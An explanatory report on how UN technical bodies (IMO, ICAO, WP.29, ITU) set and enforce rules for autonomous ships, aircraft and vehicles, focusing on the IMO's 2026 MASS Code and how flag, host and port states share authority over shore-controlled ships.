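# How international technical bodies set rules for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, and what that suggests for frontier AI

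## The four bodies and how their rules come to bind states

Autonomous and remotely operated ships, aircraft and road vehicles carry people or goods with few or no crew, pilots or drivers on board. Many of them cross borders, so governments write many of the technical rules for them together, in four bodies of the United Nations system. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) covers ships, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) covers aircraft, and WP.29, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars and lorries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers the radio links that remote control depends on. States, rather than these bodies, certify the machines and can stop them at a border.

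An officer in a control room in Norway might steer a cargo ship registered in Liberia towards the port of Rotterdam. Liberia, as the flag state, must regulate and inspect the ship wherever it sails. The Netherlands may inspect the ship on arrival and detain it if necessary, a practice known as port state control. Norway hosts the remote operations centre, the place ashore from which someone runs some or all of the ship's functions, but the articles of the main treaty on ship safety, which date from 1974, give Norway no duty towards the ship. The satellite link between the officer and the ship uses frequencies that governments allocate at the ITU.

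Liberia is also the approving state here, meaning the state whose authority certifies a ship, aircraft or vehicle and whose certificate other states accept. For an aircraft this is normally the country of registration, while for a car it can be almost any country that applies the relevant rule. Much of what follows depends on how far other states must trust that certificate.

### Ships: voluntary codes and tacit acceptance

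The IMO came into existence in 1958 and is now responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements, according to its guide, *Conventions*. The central one for autonomous ships is the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS, 1974), under which governments undertake to pass whatever laws are necessary to make ships flying their flag fit for their intended service. The convention had 162 parties by May 2016. Its technical content is in an annex, with chapters on subjects including construction, fire protection and navigation.

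The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, in which every member state has a seat, can adopt a new code as a recommendation, and each flag state then decides how much of it to use. The IMO's code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, is voluntary in this way for now. Governments can instead write a reference to a code into the annex of the SOLAS treaty. The code then binds states as the treaty does, and later changes to it follow the treaty's amendment procedure.

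Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds states on a set date unless enough of them object first. This procedure replaced one that had failed. Amendments to early conventions took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them. As more states joined, the number of acceptances required rose, often above the number the original treaty had needed to enter into force. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, and none of these sets received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included those amendments and adopted tacit acceptance.

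Article VIII of SOLAS, which South Africa has attached to its shipping law, sets out the steps for amending the convention (acts.co.za, *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, 1951). The IMO's Secretary-General circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the committee considers it. SOLAS parties that are not IMO members may join the committee to consider the proposal. At least a third of all parties must be present, and two thirds of those present and voting must approve the amendment. Parties then have two years to object, unless the meeting sets a shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object in that time, or if the objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends.

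For example, when the committee changed the Life-Saving Appliance Code, the mandatory rules for equipment such as lifeboats and lifejackets, it set 1 July 2015 as the date of presumed acceptance and 1 January 2016 as the date of entry into force (UK government, 2020). The IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the general range.

Because world shipping is concentrated on a few very large registers, the tonnage clause could in principle let a handful of flag states stop an amendment that everyone else wants. Tacit acceptance covers the annex except Chapter I, which holds the general provisions on surveys, certificates and port inspection, and this limit matters for crewless ships. Changes to that chapter or to the articles still need written acceptance from two thirds of the parties. Unless governments provide otherwise, an amendment on a ship's structure applies only to ships whose construction starts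 after the amendment enters into force.

A single government can also keep an amendment from applying to its own ships by objecting in time, but other parties then no longer have to accept its certificates on that subject. A government that only wants more time can exempt itself for a year, during which its certificates remain valid.

Day-to-day enforcement is weaker than the law-making. The IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Each flag state polices its own ships, and only the flag state can punish an offence in international waters. Port inspectors normally accept a certificate as proof that a ship complies. If they have "clear grounds for believing" that the ship does not match its papers, they can inspect further and then hold it until it can sail without danger. The IMO's one notable supervisory role concerns seafarers. Under amendments in force since 1997, its Maritime Safety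 Committee judges whether a country's training and certification meet the convention on that subject.

### Aircraft: Council standards and the right to differ

Civil aviation had the silence rule thirty years before SOLAS did. The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) established ICAO and made its Council responsible for adopting Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which the Council places in annexes to the convention. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote of the Council. The annex or amendment then becomes effective after three months, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval.

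Two thirds of ICAO's 36-member Council, or 24 states, can adopt a standard, and a majority of the 193 member states, or 97, must object to stop it. ATCNews' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026) reported that Ecuador had deposited the 128th ratification, the last needed to enlarge the Council to 40, which would raise the two-thirds threshold to 27. ICAO's website still listed 36 Council members in November 2026.

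States and international organisations nominate experts to panels that draft the text, including one panel for remotely piloted aircraft. The Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical specialists, then recommends changes for the Council to vote on. ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree on* puts the usual time from first proposal to adoption at about two years.

States can depart from the standards the Council adopts. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or thinks it necessary to keep a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice. The Council then tells the other states. A state does not need permission to differ, and the article sets no deadline for ending the difference. The duty to notify covers standards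 and procedures but not recommended practices. In effect, a government must either comply with a standard or openly admit that it does not, and the arrangement depends on how well governments report.

A state's differences from ICAO standards can still limit where its aircraft may fly. States must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness, but only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft failed an airworthiness standard when its country certified it, the certificate must list the failures, and the aircraft may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. Over the high seas, ICAO's own rules of the air apply without national variation.

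Article 8 of the Chicago Convention forbids aircraft without a pilot on board from flying over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. Even with a complete set of ICAO standards, each country on the route could therefore still refuse the flight, unless it had given permission in advance.

The convention also has penalties, which are unusual among these bodies. When two states cannot settle a disagreement over the convention or its annexes by negotiation, either can take it to the Council and appeal the Council's decision. If an airline defies the final decision, all members must keep it out of their airspace. If a state does not comply, the Assembly, in which all members sit, must suspend its votes. These penalties apply only after a formal dispute, and few gaps in safety oversight lead to one. ICAO audits states' oversight to find such gaps.

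### Road vehicles: two agreements for two ways of certifying

WP.29, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, meets in March, June and November, and any UN member may join its work despite the "Europe" in its parent body's name, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). It runs two agreements because countries certify cars in two ways.

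Under type approval, a public authority checks a vehicle model against the rules before it can be sold, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved model. Under self-certification, the manufacturer itself declares that every vehicle complies, and the regulator may test samples from the market afterwards. Most large car markets use type approval. The United States uses self-certification and has stayed out of the older agreement, whose main benefit is that members accept each other's approvals.

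That older agreement dates from 1958. Its current text, Revision 3 (United Nations, 2016), is the basis for what WP.29 calls UN Regulations. Each party has one vote, at least half the parties must be present, and a new regulation needs four fifths of those present and voting. The threshold used to be two thirds, which the European Union could reach alone because it casts its member states' votes together. Australia, Malaysia, Russia and Japan pointed this out in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*. The EU accepted the higher threshold, which fitted the negotiating objectives its governments had set, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'* (2016).

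The EU can therefore no longer pass a regulation alone, but its 27 votes are still enough to block one. Before the March 2026 session, its governments agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) to vote for changes to 18 existing regulations and for five new ones.

After the vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies all parties and a six-month period begins. The regulation fails if more than one fifth of the parties object. Otherwise, it enters into force for every party that has neither objected nor declined to apply it. The draft regulation on automated driving systems is now in this period. The United Nations (2026) sent the notice on 30 July 2026, so governments have until the end of January 2027 to object. Amendments follow the same path, except that only the parties already applying the regulation vote and object. A state can later leave a regulation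 with a year's notice.

No state has to apply a UN Regulation, but a state that does takes on a duty of mutual recognition. Under Article 3, it must let a vehicle approved by another state onto its market without requiring further tests, documents, certificates or markings. It may keep its own national rules, but it must accept the UN approval as an alternative way of meeting them. The approving authority can leave the testing to outside laboratories, known as technical services, and it must check that the factory can keep producing vehicles that match the one approved.

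Under Article 4, a country that finds a vehicle does not match its approval or the regulation reports this to the authority that approved it, which must make sure the manufacturer fixes the problem. If the vehicle breaks a technical requirement, the authority has three months, extendable once by up to three more, before it must withdraw the approval. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime after weighing the effect on safety. Article 4 gives a country much less recourse when a vehicle meets the rule but the country thinks the rule, or the approving authority's interpretation of it, is too lenient. Disputes over interpretation go to negotiation.

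Under the agreement, a state may also approve a vehicle whose new technology conflicts with an existing requirement, but only after four fifths of the voting parties consent.

The second treaty is the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998). Governments designed it to work with either method of certification. It was to take effect with five parties, including the European Community, Japan and the United States, or at a later date with eight parties if only one of those three had joined. A Global Technical Regulation needs consensus, so a single objection from a party present and voting blocks it, though abstentions do not count. The objecting party must explain its objection in writing within sixty days, or its vote counts as a yes.

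Even a regulation adopted by consensus does little to bind governments. A government that votes in favour must put the regulation through its own domestic rule-making process and try to decide quickly. It may still reject the regulation, in which case it sends the UN its reasons. Until it decides, it reports on its progress once a year. The agreement contains no mutual recognition. Each country approves vehicles, or lets manufacturers certify them, under its own law, and the preamble recognises its right to adopt stricter rules. A Global Technical Regulation is thus harder to pass than a UN Regulation and weaker once passed, because the agreement has to accommodate both the United States and the European Union.

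### Radio: one binding treaty and many recommendations

The ITU's instruments differ from one another more than those of the other bodies do. Article 4 of the ITU Constitution makes the Administrative Regulations, which consist of the International Telecommunication Regulations and the Radio Regulations, binding on all member states. The Radio Regulations divide the radio spectrum among uses such as satellite links, aviation and broadcasting. Governments revise them at world radio conferences, held every three or four years. Each member state has one vote, but delegations try hard to avoid voting and settle most things by consensus.

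The preamble to the ITU Constitution recognises each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunications, and national authorities still license transmitters. Under the aviation treaty, an aircraft may carry a radio transmitter abroad only with a licence from its state of registration, and any use of the transmitter over another country must follow that country's rules.

ITU-T, the union's standardisation arm, produces Recommendations, which Article 4 does not list among the binding instruments. Companies can take part because the ITU Constitution entitles non-state participants called "Sector Members" to help adopt Recommendations. A Recommendation acquires legal force only when a national law or a contract refers to it. Some have great practical force anyway. The world's telephone numbering plan is an ITU-T Recommendation, and an operator that ignored it would cut its customers off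 from everybody else.

### Rules that state a goal

Rules made under any of the four procedures can be prescriptive or goal-based. A prescriptive rule fixes the design, such as the number and position of lamps. A goal-based rule states the required result and lets the builder choose how to achieve it. Vehicle regulators have long preferred to regulate results where they can. The 1958 Agreement calls for requirements that are "performance oriented wherever appropriate", and the 1998 Agreement has a similar clause. Crewless machines push rule-makers further towards goal-based rules, because nobody can list in advance every situation the software will meet.

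Under goal-based rules, inspectors no longer have a list of parts to check. One alternative is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The builder of a ship with no crew on the bridge might argue that its cameras and radar keep as good a lookout as a human officer, and support this with sea trials, an analysis of what happens when a camera fails, and a plan for losing the link to shore. The approving authority then has to judge whether the argument holds.

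This changes what countries accept under mutual recognition. Accepting a foreign laboratory's measurement of a headlamp carries little risk, because any competent laboratory should get nearly the same number. But two authorities may reasonably disagree about the same safety case, so a country that must accept another's approval is relying on the other authority's judgement, and on whatever skill, staff and independence that authority has.

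| Body and instrument | Vote | Binding force | Approving state | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO: voluntary codes | Committee resolution | None; flag states may choose to apply them | Flag state | Flag state |
| IMO: codes mandatory under SOLAS | Two thirds of parties present and voting, then tacit acceptance | Binds all parties except those that object in time | Flag state | Flag state, then port state control |
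| ICAO: SARPs | Two thirds of the Council; a majority of all members can disapprove | Standards bind, but a state may notify a difference under Article 38 | State of registration | State of registration; ICAO audits the states |
| WP.29: UN Regulations (1958 Agreement) | Four fifths of parties present and voting; fails if more than one fifth object within six months | Binds parties that apply the regulation, with mutual recognition | Any party that applies the regulation and has the technical competence | Approving authority; other parties can report faults and suspend sales |
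| WP.29: Global Technical Regulations (1998 Agreement) | Consensus of parties present and voting | Parties that vote yes must consider adopting it; no mutual recognition | Each country for its own market, or none under self-certification | National regulator |
| ITU: Radio Regulations | One vote per state, in practice consensus | Binds member states | State that licenses the transmitter | National radio authorities |
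| ITU: ITU-T Recommendations | Member states, with companies taking part | None, unless a law or contract refers to them | None | Nobody, unless a law or contract provides for it |

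## Autonomous ships: nine years to a voluntary code

The IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 as a recommendation. Governments had put the subject on the IMO's agenda nine years earlier, and a binding version will not be in force before 2032.

In February 2017, nine governments asked IMO's Maritime Safety Committee for a "regulatory scoping exercise", a review of how far the existing treaties would have to change before autonomous ships could sail under them (IMO, *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2017). The nine were Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

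Within two months the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a federation of transport unions, objected to the plan. Its reply, also titled *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2017), argued that the proposal assumed, without verification, that crewless ships were as safe and reliable as crewed ones. The committee's working methods also required a work plan to address the "human element", the IMO's term for everything people do in running ships, on board or ashore, and the ITF found almost nothing about it in this one. The ITF wanted a precise definition of an autonomous ship, and a review that also covered ships carrying a few people but no qualified officers.

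The committee agreed to the exercise in June 2017 and expected to finish by mid-2020. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 98th session, 7-16 June 2017* (2017) lists several of the federation's demands, nearly word for word, as suggestions from delegations, including a study of how reliable the underlying software and communications were. The committee also agreed to consider who would be responsible after an accident.

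### Sorting the existing treaties

In May 2018 the committee adopted a working definition of a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS): one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". It also described four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board run the ship, with some automated processes and software that supports their decisions.
2. Someone in another place controls the ship, but seafarers are on board.
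3. Someone in another place controls the ship and no seafarers are on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and acts on them by itself.

According to IMO, the degrees were not a ranking, and a ship could operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. The first degree covered ships much like those already in service. As the ITF had pointed out, the newest bridges already gave officers this kind of software.

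The exercise had two steps. First, governments checked how each provision in a list of treaties would apply to a ship at each degree of autonomy. The list included SOLAS, the collision regulations and the conventions on load lines, training, tonnage and search and rescue. Some provisions would prohibit the ship, and some would apply as they stood. Others would apply but need amending or clarifying, and a few would not apply because they concerned only people on board. Second, governments looked for the best remedy, which could be a new interpretation, an amendment or a new instrument.

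The committee tested the method on a few rules, including the SOLAS requirement that every ship have its own plan for recovering people from the water. The rule does not forbid crewless ships, but such plans normally rely on people on deck. Governments were still working on a closely related question in June 2025, when they decided that crewless ships should be able to assist people in distress and would need a plan for doing so, according to the trade news site MarineLink.

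The committee approved the results in May 2021, a year later than planned, and published them as circular MSC.1/Circ.1638. The review found that many treaty rules assumed a crew on board. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* mentions rules on manual operations, bridge alarms, firefighting, cargo stowage, maintenance, watchkeeping and the documents a ship must carry. The most urgent gaps were in basic definitions. Governments had to decide what "master" and "crew" meant for a ship with nobody on it, and whether an operator ashore counted as a seafarer. The review favoured a single new goal-based instrument over amending the treaties one by one.

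Even then the committee did not start drafting immediately, because it had decided that any further work on autonomous ships needed a new proposal with its own justification. Japan and Russia submitted one for the committee's next session (IMO, 2022).

Shipowners did not have to wait for the code before running trials. In June 2019 the committee approved interim guidelines, MSC.1/Circ.1604, under which a trial should be at least as safe as the existing rules require. The guidelines are still described as interim. When someone proposed in autumn 2025 to review them once the code was complete, the working group replied that this was outside its remit.

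### From a 2024 target to a 2026 code

The Maritime Safety Committee agreed in October 2021 to develop a goal-based code, and the IMO's legal and port formalities committees followed in the first half of 2022. The first road map, from April 2022, set targets of the second half of 2024 for a voluntary code and 1 January 2028 for a binding one to enter into force.

In October 2022 governments and observer organisations volunteered to draft individual sections of the code. Jérôme Faivre of the classification society Bureau Veritas, a company that surveys ships against technical rules, lists the volunteers in the presentation *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (2026). Japan led on navigation, the United Kingdom on remote operation, Russia on the operational context, and China and Turkey jointly on connectivity. Eighteen states signed up to work on navigation, but only five joined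 the section on safety and comfort of personnel, which the ITF led. The sections on structure and maritime security had no leader at that point.

Some early decisions kept the code short. In June 2023 the working group agreed not to recommend any particular method of risk assessment, so that flag states, designers and operators could choose one that suited the ship. This makes it more likely that two flag states will judge the same design differently. The group also decided that the collision regulations needed no amendment and that the code should explain how to apply them to a ship without a crew. It planned to draw on software standards from other industries.

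Progress was slower than the road map assumed. By December 2024 the group had finished chapters on risk assessment, connectivity, and search and rescue, but much work remained. According to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*, the committee then moved adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026. It planned to begin work on the binding code in 2028, the year that code was due to take effect under the original road map.

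The chapter on the human element was the main cause of delay in the last stage. By June 2025 the group had finished most of the other chapters, but Faivre shows five that had to wait for it: definitions, surveys and certification, operational context, system design, and software principles. A designer cannot settle what a control system must display, or when it must hand over control, without knowing who will be watching, where they will be and what training they will have. The chapter was completed at an extra meeting from 29 September to 3 October 2025, eight years after the ITF had complained that the human element was missing from the plan.

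### What governments disputed at adoption

The committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code) as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the Code's first two parts are prescriptive and the third is goal-based. The Code applies to cargo ships that fall under Chapter I of SOLAS, and it supplements SOLAS and the other binding treaties, which continue to apply. The Liberian ship registry's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (LISCR, 2026) explains that the Code is for autonomous or remote functions that the existing instruments cannot adequately deal with.

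Delegations generally supported finishing the Code at this session but disagreed about how much it had settled. Some called the text mature and wanted to defer any substantial new matter. Others warned against rules that would create unintended barriers while the technology was still changing. Several concerns had little to do with engineering.

One was the status of the people ashore. The 1978 convention on training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW) covers seafarers serving on board ships and requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a place directly associated with it. An officer working ashore does not easily fit either description. The autumn meeting had drafted two paragraphs to deal with this. The first allows a flag state to consider the STCW standards for roles in a remote operations centre, and the second allows it to treat the centre as directly associated with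 the bridge and as part of the machinery space.

One delegation argued that nobody yet had enough experience with remote operations centres to decide whether they could count as part of the bridge, and that governments should judge this from operating evidence. It also insisted that the paragraphs must not change existing watchkeeping duties. The working group kept both paragraphs, so each flag state that uses the Code can decide the matter for itself.

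The committee took the same approach to training. It agreed on general provisions in the voluntary Code, more detailed guidance after adoption, and binding standards at some later date. The Code therefore took effect before the IMO had guidance on how to train or certify a remote operator.

The Cook Islands delegation thought the draft gave too little weight to the human element. It asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers whom autonomous ships might displace, particularly those from developing countries. The Code is a safety instrument, so there is no obvious place in it to address this. Later in the session, delegations asked that the next phase take account of the effects on states that supply seafarers and on coastal, port and archipelagic states.

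Regulating autonomous ships is also a problem for developing countries. Many are at an early stage, and delegations pointed to shortages of technical expertise, legal preparation and oversight institutions. A goal-based code makes this harder because it relies heavily on the judgement of the officials who apply it. These countries can choose not to apply the Code while it is voluntary, but autonomous ships approved elsewhere may still call at their ports.

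One delegation raised the possibility of strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, under which an owner pays for damage whether or not anyone was at fault. It wanted the work to stay consistent with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, especially on the duties of the flag state and the master, and it restated its right to regulate autonomous ships entering its waters. The IMO's Legal Committee is mainly responsible for liability and has a separate road map for autonomous ships.

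### An experience-building phase without a framework

Governments postponed many of these disagreements to the experience-building phase, when states use the voluntary Code and report results before a binding version is written. For example, Saudi Arabia had proposed provisions on how people and automated systems interact, and the committee put the proposal on the list of documents to consider during that phase.

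The committee formally established the phase in May 2026 and asked its working group to design a framework if time permitted. Japan proposed a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on the phase the IMO ran for its Ballast Water Management Convention. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines so that the binding code would not slip again. Other delegations wanted to keep the reporting burden light, or warned that meeting the 2030 target should not come before the quality of the rules. Another proposal was to analyse network capacity, with the ITU involved, because the Code did not yet cover connectivity in enough detail.

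The working group ran out of time and, according to IMO, neither discussed a framework nor prepared the requests to the six specialist sub-committees that are to review the Code. IMO has left both tasks to the committee's next session, along with the design of a reporting template and a data repository. That session will run from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of early December the Code has been in effect for five months without an agreed way to report on its use. The May 2026 session's road map had always left the framework to December, but the delay still matters because work on the binding text is due to start in 2028.

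Under the current road map (IMO, 2026), governments would adopt the binding code by 1 July 2030 and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

The original date of 2028 moved four years, to 2032, because the committee normally brings SOLAS amendments into force together every four years. The next date is 2036, so a code adopted a few months after the July 2030 deadline could be delayed by another four years unless governments made an exception.

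Standards for the AI itself are another gap. Austria and other states asked the May session for urgent work on performance standards for AI in navigation, radio and other ship equipment. One view was that a new work item at the next meeting would be premature. Another was that fleets already used AI widely and that any standard should also cover companies ashore. The committee invited interested governments to prepare a proposal, for a future session, on a non-mandatory instrument for AI in safety-critical equipment.

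### Ships already in service

The ships themselves have also developed slowly. In May 2017, a month before the committee's first decision, the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara announced the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship that it planned to operate autonomously from 2020. The ship began commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, on a short route between Norwegian ports. SOLAS generally applies only to international voyages, so Norway could set the rules for this route without waiting for the IMO.

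Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme is the larger test. Japan told the May 2026 session that the second stage involved trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres to prepare for commercial use. Russia submitted results from Russian-flagged autonomous ships. Five North Sea countries (Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom) have a memorandum on sharing what they learn about autonomous shipping. Faivre reports that France and Germany joined it in 2025.

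According to IMO, few ships operate without a crew or under remote control, although successful trials are becoming more common. This suggests that the Code's delay has so far held back little shipping. The small number of ships also limits what IMO can learn from the experience-building phase by 2028, when drafting of the binding code should begin. Much of the evidence will come from a handful of ships, mostly from countries with strong maritime administrations. Trials in which the waters, flag and control centre all belong to one country leave out the hardest case for international rules, in which they belong to three different states.

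## Flag states and ships commanded from shore

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* leaves nearly every decision about a crewless ship to its flag state, even when the control centre is in a second country and the ship sails through the waters of a third. The flag state decides whether the Code applies, approves the design, and certifies both the ship and the control centre. The adopted Code is voluntary, so its provisions bind a shipowner only if the flag state makes them a condition of approval.

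### From design to certificate

The flag state first decides whether the Code applies to a ship. In practice, the Code covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, but not warships or high-speed cargo craft. The ship must have systems for autonomous or remote operation, and the flag state must judge that complying with the existing rules would be "impracticable or insufficient". Extra automation alone is not enough, because the technology has to support or replace work that the crew would otherwise do. Two flag states could reach different decisions about the same ship, and the Code does not require either to explain its decision to other governments.

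If the Code applies, the company seeking approval takes the ship through five steps with the flag state. The steps may overlap, and the flag state may accept a different process.

1. **Preliminary design.** The company describes the ship in a concept of operations, makes a first assessment of the main risks and proposes the criteria for approval.
2. **Approval of the preliminary design.** The company submits a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks people and software will perform, and a plan for testing. It also lists every existing rule from which the ship will depart and argues that the alternative is as safe.
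3. **Testing.** The company tests individual systems, then the whole ship. It may use simulation, but not as a substitute for full-scale tests.
4. **Final approval.** The company states that the evidence meets the agreed criteria, and surveyors carry out the initial survey.
5. **Operation.** If the company later changes the concept of operations, it must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

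The concept of operations sets the ship's limits, known as its operational envelope. These include the area where it may sail, the weather it can handle and the radio coverage it needs. They can also include a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. If a camera fails but the ship can still stay within its envelope, it is in a "degraded state" and may continue. If it leaves the envelope, perhaps because its connection to shore is too weak, it must enter a fallback state that the designers have prepared and tested, which might mean stopping or dropping anchor. There are also contingency plans for situations worse than these.

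The risk assessment has to show that the ship meets the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the Code gives no figure for that level. The company and the flag state agree on the criteria, and the flag state decides what expertise the assessors need. The file amounts to a safety case, and its quality depends on how hard the flag state's officials question it.

A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate from its flag state or from an organisation the flag state recognises, usually a classification society. The certificate has a tick box for each of the Code's nine technical chapters, from navigation to machinery, so a port inspector can see which ones the flag state applied. An attached record describes the concept of operations, lists the departures from existing rules and names the approved control centres. Surveys follow the cycle of the ship's SOLAS certificates,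 with a check every year. A major software update can trigger an extra survey if it might affect the security or stability of a system.

A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates, so a centre running ten ships under four flags would hold ten certificates from four governments. Each certificate comes with a record of the centre's restrictions and communication links. Each flag state also approves staff numbers for its own ships, and if a centre operates several ships, all the flag states concerned must approve an overall watchkeeping plan. Adding another ship may reopen the earlier approvals, since an operator who can safely watch one ship may not manage two.

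Supervision of a shared centre still has a gap. A flag state that withdraws a centre's certificate for one ship should review the other certificates it has issued to that centre, but the Code includes no instruction to warn the other flag states whose ships the same people are steering.

### Who issues provisional certificates

Once a ship's individual systems have passed their tests, it may start operating under a provisional certificate before its full-scale tests. During the May 2026 session, delegations noted that it was unclear who should issue this certificate, the flag state or the coastal state whose waters the ship would use. They wanted the Code to settle this before adoption, according to IMO.

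The adopted text requires "the Administration" to issue the certificate and specify the period and area of the tests. The Code does not define this term, so it takes its meaning from SOLAS, where it refers to the government of the state whose flag the ship flies (the flag state).

The final wording is narrower than the draft that Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) reviewed in February. In IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), an organisation recognised by the flag state could also issue provisional certificates. The adopted provision leaves this out, although the printed form still has a line for an authorised organisation.

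The coastal state's position is less clear. The flag state specifies the test area, which could lie in another country's waters, but the provision does not mention that country's consent. The resolution adopting the Code partly addresses this by urging governments to facilitate the operation of autonomous ships if they are satisfied that the ships comply, "together with any additional measures necessary" for safety within their own jurisdictions. A coastal state can cite this passage to set conditions on a trial, but it has no formal role in approving it.

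### A master who may be ashore

Every ship under the Code should have one human master at any given time, whatever its mode of operation, and the master should have the means to intervene. The master may command from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but otherwise should be on the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, for example as control passes from a centre in Europe to one in Asia. Each needs enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking over.

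The Code sets no limit on the number of ships one master may command and leaves this to the flag state when it decides on staffing. The flag state may also count work in a control centre as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. An officer could then stay qualified for years without going to sea.

The person in charge must be able to override the autonomous navigation system from any place that can control the ship's navigation. The override should be simple, take effect at once and work independently of the system it overrides. Only one place may have control at a time. An override from shore needs a working link, so the link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If the link fails anyway, or intruders break into the shore control centre's systems, the ship should go into a fallback state.

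The ship's systems should also store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the operators and the software did. The minimum is the same for the long-term memory of voyage data recorders on ordinary ships, and the Code requires those recorders too. The flag state and accident investigators may ask for the logs. In February, the three governments and IACS had suggested giving the same right to the port and coastal states where a ship operates, but the adopted text does not include this. A port inspector who suspects that a ship has repeatedly ignored the collision rules therefore cannot use the Code to demand the data needed to check.

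Rescue is the hardest duty to carry out from shore. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges each state to require the masters of its ships to help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without seriously endangering the ship or those on board. Besides a rescue plan, the Code calls for equipment that people can use safely without a crew to help them. Survivors need somewhere safe to stay until they reach land, and a way to talk to the control centre. The law scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that appointing a master does not fulfil this duty if the ship and the centre are not built to make a rescue possible.

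The chapter on rescue is also hard to reconcile with the rules on command. Those rules say the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, which, read literally, would apply as soon as a crewless ship picked up a survivor. The drafters clearly expected the master to remain ashore, since they provided for survivors to speak to the centre. The binding version will probably need an exception.

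### One ship, three countries

The Liberian cargo ship steered from Norway towards Rotterdam shows how these powers are divided. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's open registry, has an office in Dulles, Virginia, according to its *LEG 113 meeting summary*. A classification society's surveyor in Oslo might inspect the Norwegian centre on Liberia's behalf. The certificate would carry Liberia's authority even if no Liberian official had visited the centre.

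| | Liberia (flag state) | Norway (hosts the centre) | Netherlands (port state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Approves, surveys and certifies it; can withdraw the certificate | No role | Can inspect it in port and detain it |
| Control centre | Surveys and certifies it for this ship; can withdraw the certificate | Can inspect it under national law | No access |
| Master and operators ashore | Approves their number and qualifications | Can apply its labour law | Can check documents |
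| Logged data | Available on request | Available for an accident investigation | Available for an accident investigation |

Liberia has no police powers in Norway, so its surveyor can enter the centre only because the operator wants to keep the certificate. Norway can inspect the building as it would any other workplace, and could pass a law on control centres, but the Code gives it no task there. If Norwegian inspectors found exhausted staff, the Code would not oblige them to tell Liberia or the Netherlands.

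Dutch inspectors can detain the ship in Rotterdam, but they cannot enter the centre in Norway. If they suspect that one operator is controlling too many ships, detaining this ship does not stop the operator from steering others towards Hamburg or Antwerp.

The Netherlands has less power over a ship that passes through its territorial sea without calling at a port. Under Article 21 of UNCLOS, a coastal state may not impose its own rules on the design, construction, crewing or equipment of passing foreign ships, except to give effect to generally accepted international rules. Da Luz also argues that a voluntary code cannot simply count as generally accepted practice under Article 94. Coastal states may therefore struggle to enforce the Code against passing ships until governments make it binding.

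### What a flag state owes, and the open registries

Countries trusted each other's flags before the Code existed, and that trust already had weaknesses. Article 91 of UNCLOS, adopted in 1982, lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but does not define the term. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively. It did not accept that other states could challenge a registration because the link was missing. Governments had tried to define the link in a 1986 convention on ship registration, but too few joined for it to enter into force.

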